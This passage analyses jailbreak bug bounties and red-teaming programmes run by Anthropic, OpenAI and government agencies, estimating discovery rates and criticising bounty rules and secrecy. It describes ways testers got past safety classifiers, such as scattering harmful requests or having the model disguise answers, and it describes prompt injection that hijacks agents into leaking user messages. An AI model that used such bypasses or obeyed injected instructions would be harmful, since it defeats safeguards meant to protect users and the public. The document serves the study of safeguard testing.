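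### Reading a zero

The same model gives a way of stating what the invited round did establish. No amount of unsuccessful testing can show that the rate of finds is zero, but it can make high rates implausible. We can look for the rate at which 4,720 hours of testing would produce nothing only 5% of the time:

e^(−4,720λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/4,720, or about one find per 1,570 hours.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding nothing would have been less than 5%. The general rule is to divide the hours by three.

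One person working forty hours a week would need about nine months to put in 1,570 hours. The bound is more than twice the public demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, so the invited result is compatible with a filter twice as easy to break as the one the public broke.

If testers spent only 3,242 hours, the low end of Sharma and colleagues' interval, the bound becomes one find per 1,080 hours. Anthropic has since reported that testers found no universal jailbreaks in a later version of the filter after 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Taken alone, those hours rule out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. A system just as easy to break as the public demo's would have had about a 63% chance of surviving that test.

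### Why the hours are not interchangeable

The chance of finding a jailbreak in any given hour probably isn't constant, because people spend much of their time learning what the filter reacts to. If it were constant, a thousand people trying for one hour each would be as likely to succeed as ten people trying for a hundred hours each. Besides the later attack that took one tester 100 hours to find, Cunningham and colleagues report four attacks that got a different system to answer every question. The testers estimated that these took 27 hours each on average. A crowd could add up many hours and still have almost no chance of finding attacks like these if everyone gave up after 43 minutes.

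The timing of the four clearances in the public demo also fits a constant rate poorly. All four came in the last two of the seven days, which would have a probability of (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%, if each were equally likely to come on any day. A skilled person may need five or six days to work through eight levels, or the prizes announced on the third day may have drawn in people who would not otherwise have taken part. Participants may also have borrowed ideas from one another, in which case the four clearances are not independent.

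Sharing also matters when the count is zero, because testers repeat one another's early attempts, so 4,720 recorded hours may contain far fewer hours of distinct effort. The true upper bound would then be higher than one per 1,570 hours. Learning can shift the rate in either direction. For example, a group that was close to a breakthrough when the programme ended would have had a higher rate in the next thousand hours than in the last thousand.

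The rate also depends on who is testing. Cunningham and colleagues describe another filter, which they tested through a bounty programme. Paid participants made 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got fully detailed answers to all the questions. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

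## Anthropic's standing invitation-only programme, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, three months after the public demo, Anthropic again limited testing to people it had selected. It gave them an updated, unreleased version of its filters on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants from the 2024 round took part from the start, and others with a record of jailbreaking could apply to join. The round ended on 18 May.

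Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a programme on its new model, Claude Opus 4, and kept accepting applications. By March 2026 it had an ongoing bounty on models already in public use, with a top reward of $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Strictly speaking, an offer without an end date is a private bug bounty, but Anthropic still runs occasional rounds within the programme to test filters it hopes to release.

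A standing programme lets testers report an attack whenever they find one, not only during a fixed round. The drawback is that testers now do much of their work on a system that malicious users can also reach, so an attacker may find a flaw first.

### What testers receive and what they sign

Anthropic said in 2025 that it limited entry so that it could give testers timely feedback. That is a fair reason, since open bounties attract many worthless reports that take up staff time. Under the 2026 terms, restricted entry also limits who sees the test questions. Testers must extract answers to a set of harmful questions about biology, which Anthropic shows only to people it has accepted.

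Accepted testers get a free model alias, a name they put in requests to Anthropic's servers to reach a copy of the model and classifiers that protect Anthropic's most advanced public product. They may use it only for authorised red teaming. Anthropic used to give testers credits to spend on queries. Cunningham and colleagues say the alias made the process easier for participants and helped prevent misuse of the platform.

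Anthropic also uses the programme to test its monitoring. Besides the filters that block answers immediately, it runs slower classifiers over past conversations to find people who got past them. Anthropic knows that bounty participants are attacking, so it can check how many of them the monitoring detects. But this test may be too easy, because testers with permission to attack, unlike criminals, have no need to hide.

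In return, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to describe any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or to discuss the questions, filters, models or other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, use and publish whatever testers submit. Outsiders therefore learn about the programme's findings mainly when Anthropic decides to publish them.

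The scope has narrowed from four kinds of weapon to biology. The bounty also covers only the classifiers, and Anthropic directs reports of ordinary software faults, such as misconfigurations, to a separate channel. The boundary matters because the nearest thing to a universal jailbreak in 2024 came from a fault in the software around a classifier, and Anthropic did not count it. The company has since changed its view, calling jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures "legitimate vulnerabilities" in its 2025 report on safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues also list reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. A tester who gets forbidden answers through a misconfiguration in 2026 still has to work out whether to report it through the bounty, the only one of the two channels that advertises $35,000.

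### How the findings entered a safety report

Anthropic has used the bounty as evidence that its safeguards meet a standard it set for itself. That standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for deciding what protection a model needs. It applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, or for which Anthropic cannot rule this out. ASL-3 safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, which Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm.

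Most of the red-teaming figures in the report come from older tests. Anthropic cites the 2024 round and the public demo. The four people who passed every level of the demo each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic concedes that the filters it was about to deploy were smaller than the ones in those tests and set to refuse less, so they might also be weaker. The public version of the report says only that the bounty and other red teaming had found "several" methods of extracting information from the filters planned for release, that the information was usually much degraded, and that Anthropic had an effective remedy for each method. The report gives no count of hours or queries for these finds, and it does not separate the bounty's from anyone else's.

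The safeguards report had said only that there were "several" flaws. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported 13 high-risk flaws in a filter protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The May 2025 round used the same model, so it probably produced at least some of them.

Anthropic also tested new filters on old attacks. It replayed successful attacks from an early bounty round against two systems. Its previous system blocked 93.1% of them, and the version it was about to release blocked 98.3%. In another experiment, it split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 testing into an earlier and a later half, had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a filter on them. The new filter took under an hour to build and cut the success rate of the later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also increased the share of harmless questions blocked in a set of advanced biology problems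 from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly block variations on a known attack. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because both halves came from the same programme, whose testers attacked the same filter and often repeated one another's ideas. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get past this kind of defence completely.

Anthropic ran a small trial to examine how much a jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had the guarded model with a tool that ran an expert red-teamer's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model produced significantly better plans than either of the others. The jailbreak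 group did not differ significantly from the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers much worse. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak degrades answers as much.

### The bounty as an alarm

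The safeguards report also relies on the bounty to limit how long jailbreaks remain usable. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, assuming it would learn of each one soon after it appeared, partly through the bounty, and fix it quickly. It also thought an attacker was unlikely to use a privately discovered jailbreak for long, partly because bounty participants would be looking for it too.

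Participants search for jailbreaks only if the pay is good enough. At the time, rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a top-rated jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. That figure assumes the search is certain to succeed. If one in ten such searches succeeded, the expected reward would be $52 an hour. The 2024 round paid about $20 per estimated hour.

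Anthropic recognises that a tester might earn more by selling a jailbreak than by reporting it. It said it would look for black markets where universal jailbreaks fetched more than its own rewards, and would track how many people were actively testing. If either check revealed a serious problem, the executive responsible for the policy would have to investigate and act within 30 days. These checks are sensible, although the number of active testers is weak evidence of whether the best ones are taking part.

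### Flaws per thousand queries

Once testers begin to succeed, the number of hours without a success stops being a useful measure. Cunningham and colleagues instead compared four systems by discovery rate, the number of high-risk flaws found per thousand queries. A flaw was high-risk if an attack drew answers in half detail to more than five of eight questions.

The oldest system used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. Testers got past it by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. Both methods made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

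Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. To reduce the computation required, it then had a small classifier screen every conversation and pass about 10% of them to a larger one. In the final production system, the screening tool is a probe, a very simple classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while the model writes.

| System | Model protected | High-risk flaws | Queries | Flaws per thousand queries | 95% interval |
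|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The query counts include only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a rule meant to exclude anyone using the free access for other purposes. It is much better than the 2024 rule. All four systems refuse fewer than one in a thousand ordinary queries, so someone above 5% is almost certainly attacking. But the rule could also exclude an exceptionally good tester whose attacks the filter seldom recognised.

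Cunningham and colleagues conclude from these rates that the production system was the most robust. They did not publish the intervals in the last column, which follow from the constant-rate model with queries in place of hours. Let *m* be the number of flaws that we would expect in the production system's 198,000 queries. The chance of finding at most one is

e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*),

which falls to 2.5% when *m* is about 5.57. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), which falls to 2.5% when *m* is about 0.025. Dividing both values by 198 gives the range from 0.0001 to 0.028 flaws per thousand queries. The true rate could therefore be far below the published one or more than five times as high.

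All four intervals overlap, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. Testers found 14 high-risk flaws in the oldest and newest systems combined, and the newest received 22% of the queries sent to the two. If both systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 flaws in the newest.

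The evidence that the redesign helped is stronger if we combine the three newer systems, which had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If all the systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. Even this figure assumes that the flaws were found independently of one another.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that testers took 30 hours to find the production system's only high-risk flaw, longer than they took to find the first flaw in any other system. But the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even when the systems are equally hard to break. The researchers acknowledge that such measures depend heavily on the amount of testing, which is why they preferred the discovery rate.

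### The rules changed between rounds

Anthropic tested the first two systems under the same rules, then changed the rules for the last two. For these, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones to practise on, and shifted the pay from partial attacks towards universal ones. A modest new bonus added 5% for each more detailed answer, which on a $20,000 reward would be $1,000 for what might be many more hours of work. Testers also had to document how they developed an attack and estimate the time it took.

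Some of these changes would tend to raise the discovery rate and others to lower it. Practice material and higher top rewards should have helped testers find serious flaws, but lower pay for partial attacks may have discouraged people from reporting an attack that answered six questions, even though such an attack counts as high-risk. The four new questions could have been easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

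Free queries could matter even more, because the discovery rate is calculated per query. Testers with free access can try dozens of small variations, instead of choosing each attempt with some care as they would with limited credits. In the production round, testers sent about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every half minute. If testers sent ten variations of each idea instead of one, the discovery rate could fall by almost 90% even if the filter were no stronger.

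Comparisons are safer between systems that Anthropic tested under the same rules. If the oldest system and the exchange classifier were equally breakable, a result at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as the one observed would occur about 25% of the time. For the two-stage and production systems, the figure is about 51%, so their results give no real reason to think that one is stronger. In each pair, the two systems protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference between the models in the first pair matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

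The ranking by robustness is suggestive at best. Even if the production system is only as robust as the systems before it, it is a considerable improvement, because it adds about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic.

### What experts outside the bounty found

Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention than the differences between the published rates, because it was apparently a worse failure than any of the five flaws that participants reported. The discovery rate counts each flaw once, whether the attack answers six questions in half detail or all eight in full, so adding one of the outsiders' jailbreaks to the bounty's five finds would raise the rate only from 0.0088 to 0.0105 per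 thousand queries.

Cunningham and colleagues do not say who these experts were, how many jailbreaks they found, how long they took or what they knew about the filter. They thank British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for testing various versions, but do not credit any of them with these finds. We therefore cannot tell how much of the outsiders' success came from skill and how much from automation, persistence or better information. Payment may also have mattered. A long search is a financial risk for bounty hunters, who are paid only if they find something, but not for people on a salary or contract.

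This result complicates the claim that invited experts find what others miss. Anthropic had also selected the bounty's participants, and they missed the flaws despite making 569,000 queries. Being accepted through an application form evidently does not make someone one of the people most able to break the system. The outsiders also relied on automated tools, so their success does not show what people can do unaided. The footnote supports, at most, the claim that a few very capable people with good tools can find flaws that a larger selected group has missed.

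Nobody in the programme got the production system to answer all eight questions, even in half the detail. This does not rule out a universal jailbreak, because the same kind of testing had already missed universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the outside experts also attacked the production system.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SecurityBrief Asia reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives the same figure but mentions internal testing alongside the bounty, so the hours may not all have come from the bounty. Even if they did, a filter as breakable as the one in the 2025 public demo would have had about a 76% chance of passing the same test.

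Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report from researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

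The Amazon finding is consistent with the bounty's result because the bypass was narrow. Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing by governments, outside organisations and its own staff had found no universal jailbreak. The standing programme's published terms also concerned biology, so a cybersecurity bypass fell outside them. But a bounty for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to look for narrow ones, and this one was enough to take the model off the market for more than two weeks.

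The seriousness of the flaw is a separate dispute. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had lost a product launch over the finding and did this testing itself, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

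When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also published a draft scale for rating them by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, as the Amazon technique would if Anthropic's tests are right. Under the draft, Anthropic can also raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if it yields something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The biology bounty, which counts questions answered, has no similar adjustment for severity.

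## OpenAI's invited biology bounties and its public safety bounty

OpenAI began inviting outsiders to attack its biology safeguards in July 2025, five months after Anthropic's public demo. In March 2026 it added a public bounty for other AI safety flaws, but that bounty excludes jailbreaks. The rules of the two programs show which flaws OpenAI wants selected people to look for and which anyone may look for.

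### The biology rounds

The first round covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the product to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical risks. Testers had to start from a new chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

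OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms two months later but added that the attack had to work "without prompting moderation". The post does not define the phrase, but it presumably means that an attack fails if it triggers the company's monitoring. The third round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), cut the questions to five, all on biology, and dropped the $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an application for OpenAI's coding agent. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made that round a continuing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward.

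| Product in scope | Questions | Dates | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Ten, on biology and chemistry | Applications 17 to 29 July 2025; testing from 29 July | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | Applications 25 August to 15 September 2025; testing from 16 September | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, on biology | Applications 23 April to 22 June 2026; testing until 27 July | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
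| GPT-5.6 | A "predefined biosafety challenge" of unstated length | From July 2026, with no end date | $50,000 |

In the first three rounds, OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" and also considered new applicants. In its 2025 posts, OpenAI asked for experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, whereas Anthropic ignored knowledge of biology when selecting participants in 2024. Applicants in 2025 sent a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. By July 2026, OpenAI asked only for a name, an affiliation and a summary of experience. OpenAI does not explain in its announcements how it vets people, how many are on its list or how many applied.

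Everyone who is accepted signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The July 2026 post mentions an agreement but not its terms.

### What counts as a win

OpenAI asked for one prompt, which is stricter than asking for one strategy that the attacker may adapt to each question. The tester in the earlier example noticed that a chatbot's safeguards weakened in very long conversations. Read literally, a rule that demands a single prompt from a clean chat would exclude the flaw she found even if it exposed every answer, though she might still receive a discretionary award.

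The moderation rule also excludes some attacks that work, since someone who extracts five answers before losing their account still has those answers. This may not worry OpenAI much. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for a later model, OpenAI hypothesises, much as Anthropic did, that a person trying to cause severe biological harm would need help with many steps, so blocks and bans would get in their way.

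Cutting the questions from ten to five should have made the prize easier to win. If a prompt had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and on all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The real difference is probably smaller, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one biology question is likely to help with the next. OpenAI may also have kept the hardest five questions, which would narrow the difference further. The published terms don't specify how detailed an answer must be, and in Anthropic's test the passing mark largely determined whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak.

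Paying only the first finder gives people little incentive to search for long. If forty equally skilled people took part and there was an even chance that one of them would succeed, each could expect about $313 (half of $25,000, divided by forty). Someone who put in twenty hours could expect less than $16 an hour, plus whatever OpenAI chose to pay for partial results. A first-finder rule also makes a published result less informative, since one winner could mean there was one way past the safeguards or a dozen. The July 2026 post no longer specifies that the award goes to the first finder, though it does not promise later finders the full amount.

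### A continuing programme and a larger reward

The July post describes the new programme as part of OpenAI's efforts to strengthen its biology safeguards, but gives no reason for doubling the reward. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* says the company aims to continuously find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The post does not state that goal, but it would be sensible, because once a round with a fixed end date closes, nobody is paid to attack a product that people still use.

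OpenAI may have offered the higher reward because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, which would be mildly reassuring about the safeguards. It may also have had too few good applicants, or wanted to outbid Anthropic, which was already offering up to $35,000. Neither of these reasons would be evidence about the safeguards.

The programme is continuing, but GPT-5.5 left its scope after 27 July, so a tester who broke the model the next day could not claim the reward, even if customers were still using it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The published terms do not list any GPT-6 model, but in its July post OpenAI promises to cover frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", which suggests that it meant to include later models. OpenAI also said it would tell its researchers about changes in scope, so it may have added Astra without announcing it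 publicly.

### The public Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as ordinary security flaws. It runs on Bugcrowd and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Top reports must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it.

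Much of the public bounty's scope concerns agents, which can act on a user's behalf. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page that makes any agent that reads it send the attacker the user's private messages. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The bounty also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or do other things that could cause plausible and material harm. Beyond agents, it accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning, and of ways to evade account restrictions and bans.

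Reports of hijacked agents qualify only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. A hijack that works one time in ten therefore does not qualify, even though an attacker whose hidden instruction reached 10,000 agents could expect to take over about 1,000 of them. The rule saves reviewers from chasing rare failures, but it does not account for how many people an attack can reach, which also affects the harm.

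A fixed threshold is also hard to apply near the boundary. If a hijack works exactly half the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times and requires at least five successes will wrongly reject it about 38% of the time. If the hijack works 70% of the time, the same check will wrongly reject it about 5% of the time. The announcement does not specify how many attempts OpenAI makes.

Jailbreaks are out of scope for the public bounty. OpenAI will not pay, for example, for getting the model to use rude language or return information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. For more serious subjects, it points researchers to its occasional private campaigns, such as the biology rounds. It may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

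| Flaw | Where it goes | Top published reward |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards | Invited biology bounty | $50,000 |
| Hidden text that hijacks an agent at least half the time | Public Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 |
| Access to data or features beyond a user's permissions | Public Security Bug Bounty | $100,000 before bonuses |
| A jailbreak on another dangerous subject | A private campaign, if one is open, or the case-by-case rule | None stated |
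| A jailbreak that produces only rude language | None | None |

The figure for security flaws comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), which reports a November 2026 increase. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also planning a security sprint with outside researchers at the time.

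### Why jailbreaks and hijacked agents go to different places

In its announcements, OpenAI tells researchers where to report each kind of flaw but doesn't explain why it separates them. The reason is probably that the reports require different evidence. To show that an agent can be hijacked, a researcher can plant an instruction on her own web page and get the agent to send her a made-up password. This harms nobody, and a reviewer can repeat the test. A report of a biology jailbreak involves the sensitive questions and dangerous answers discussed earlier, which are safer if only a small group sees them.

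The two problems also call for different kinds of search. An agent may read any website and connect to many outside tools, so a large crowd with varied habits will try combinations that a small team would not think of. The biology challenge has one narrow target, so persistence and skill probably matter more than the number of participants.

Jailbreaks may also be too numerous for an open offer. In the Astra card, OpenAI calls them "endemic" and says any model of this kind likely has some universal jailbreaks. Publicly offering to pay for every one could become very expensive, especially if many reports described slight variations on the same trick. Hijacks can also recur in new forms, but OpenAI can sometimes block them with a specific change to the product, such as asking the user to confirm before the agent sends anything.

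Finally, a biology tester looks a lot like an attacker. The Astra card describes reviews of accounts that repeatedly seek risky biological help, and OpenAI may restrict or ban those accounts. If OpenAI opened the biology bounty to the public, a real attacker could claim to be a tester. With an invitation list, the company knows in advance who has permission to test.

These are good reasons to keep the biology challenge private, but splitting the bounties this way leaves a gap. The invited bounty covered chemistry in 2025 but has covered only biology since April 2026. Someone who now finds a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons must rely on the public bounty's case-by-case rule, because its general terms exclude jailbreaks. The same applies to people OpenAI turned down for the biology programme who find a biology jailbreak on their own.

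### How OpenAI says it chooses and equips testers

OpenAI has described its other work with outside experts more fully. Ahmad and colleagues explain that staff usually decide first what to test, using early evaluations, past problems and expected uses of the model. They ask what could go wrong, who could be hurt and who might cause it. They then look for experts to investigate those questions, and these experts may widen or narrow the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, experience with disinformation and bias mattered more. The right mix of experts may also vary by profession, education, age, gender, location and language.

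Testers may get a model at any of four stages. Before OpenAI adds safeguards, they can test what the model can do, though the results may be outdated by the time it is released. Once some safeguards are in place, they can test whether the model refuses harmful requests. A nearly finished system also includes filters outside the model, but it may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the public product. Only the released product has every safeguard, and by then ordinary users have access too. The first two biology rounds tested released products, since OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it announced the rounds.

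Some campaigns give testers open-ended instructions, so they can find problems that nobody had listed. People testing GPT-4o's speech feature discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used the data to build safeguards and automated tests for unauthorised voices. A bounty that pays for answers to ten biology questions could not have rewarded that discovery.

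More recently, OpenAI contracted four private red-teaming organisations to attack Astra's safeguards through a testing interface that showed which stage had blocked a request. OpenAI calls this grey-box access, because testers see part of the system's workings. The organisations had worked on earlier launches, knew OpenAI's policies and combined human testers with automated methods. The biology bounty's public terms do not offer participants similar feedback.

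Ahmad and colleagues describe several limits of red teaming. A campaign examines a system at one moment, and its findings may no longer apply after an update. It takes a lot of time and money, which smaller developers may not have. Reading harmful material can distress testers, so they need fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Testers who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming must be paired with "externally specified thresholds" and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

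### What OpenAI has published about the results

None of the bounty announcements reports whether anyone won an earlier round, how many people took part, how long they spent or how many questions the best attempt answered. A system card published at launch could not have reported the first two rounds, because testing began after OpenAI had deployed the products.

All three dated rounds had taken place by the time Astra came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but does not mention the bounty. The system card's account of jailbreak testing covers automated attacks, the four private organisations and an evaluation by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It does not mention the bounty either. The card summarises an internal report and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers, so the full report may discuss the bounty.

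Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the biology safeguards held, whether the bounty attracted capable people, or whether OpenAI fixed anything because of it. As with Anthropic's result of zero, even an announcement that nobody had won would mean little without the number of hours participants spent trying.

The card does report that the private organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get past the policies and leave the model able to do useful work. The second condition is reasonable, since an attack that makes the model much less competent is less of a threat. But the card does not name the organisations or give the hours they spent, so this result has the same weakness.

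OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The company says it then put mitigations in place. One measured part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. Much of the internal testing also had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies. These results do not show that automated testing outperformed the invited experts, because it had far better information and the card does not establish that its finds met the same criteria. Still, OpenAI's published evidence about Astra includes no case of selected outside experts finding a serious jailbreak that internal testing had missed.

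SecureBio's figures are the most specific public evidence about Astra's biology safeguards. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. SecureBio cautioned that answers its test does not count as refusals can vary a good deal in risk. The test also used a prepared set of requests, so it does not show what happens when a person keeps changing a request until something works, as participants in a bounty do.

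### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The best argument for a non-disclosure agreement is that a working biology jailbreak is dangerous to publish. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing an unfamiliar technique can speed up misuse. A fix may take time, and the same technique might work on another company's model. The test questions also need protection, because OpenAI would have to write new ones if they became public. A company may also show testers more of its system if it can trust them not to describe it.

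These arguments support keeping prompts, answers and questions secret, but they do much less to justify an agreement that covers every finding and communication. Knowing the number of participants, the hours they worked or whether someone won would not enable anyone to build a weapon. Ahmad and colleagues themselves list details a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise, including the versions tested, the dates of testing, the subjects covered and the testers' backgrounds. Anthropic also binds its testers to secrecy, yet it has published counts of serious flaws and queries without publishing a usable attack.

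Broad secrecy may also affect who applies. An academic who needs publications has less reason to spend weeks on work she can never describe, and a freelance tester can't use a success to win other clients. Large prizes can make up for some of this, which may help explain why private programmes offer them. An agreement can also stop a tester from warning another developer, as in the earlier example.

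OpenAI gains from a reassuring result and also decides what to release. It has disclosed some unfavourable findings, though. It reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. The institute also found universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's monitoring systems through manual and automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to measure and strengthen those systems. The disclosure described the kinds of repair without explaining how to repeat the attacks. OpenAI could do the same for its biology bounty.

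## Government-backed exercises with selected participants

Anthropic and OpenAI looked for testers with technical expertise, but two exercises backed by government agencies in late 2024 recruited differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was involved in one that was open at first to any adult in the United States and ended with a small invited group. For the other, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited people who knew the languages and cultures of nine Asian countries. Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, helped run both.

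Majumdar and colleagues point out that most red teamers employed by developers have little training in language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing takes place in English. These gaps were a good reason to include people other than the usual red teamers.

### A public round as a qualifier

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for the organisers, describe the American exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The online round ran in September and October 2024 as part of the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST testing programme. The organisers encouraged lawyers, ethicists and policymakers to apply alongside programmers and security specialists, and 457 people enrolled.

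Participants attacked three language models in three roles: a television guide, a meal planner and a travel adviser. They tried to make the guide give away plots, the planner ignore dietary restrictions and the adviser state falsehoods. Each task stood in for something more serious. For example, a spoiler represented private or dangerous information, and an unsuitable recipe represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.

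These substitutes let NIST tell everyone exactly what counted as a failure, which a developer testing its biological weapons safeguards cannot safely do. But developers work hard to stop models from helping with weapons and have little reason to stop them from revealing how a television series ends. Success at extracting spoilers may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model protects dangerous information.

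The definition of failure was also unusually broad. Under the rules in NIST (2025), an application violated its guardrails if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so a participant could succeed by getting the television guide to refuse a harmless question. Anthropic's 2024 prototype would have done badly under this rule because it refused many requests needlessly.

Assessors judged the conversations against each scenario's written limits, which participants could study beforehand. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* lists the intended measures as the number and types of flaws, the success rate and the number of turns an attack took. A questionnaire also asked participants whether they had produced harmful output outside the scenario, so they could report problems that the organisers had not anticipated.

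### Disagreement about violations

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the whole pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot included red teaming, scripted prompts and ordinary use by volunteers. Annotators examined 508 conversations from the three kinds of test, so the resulting figures do not give a success rate for the 457 people who enrolled online.

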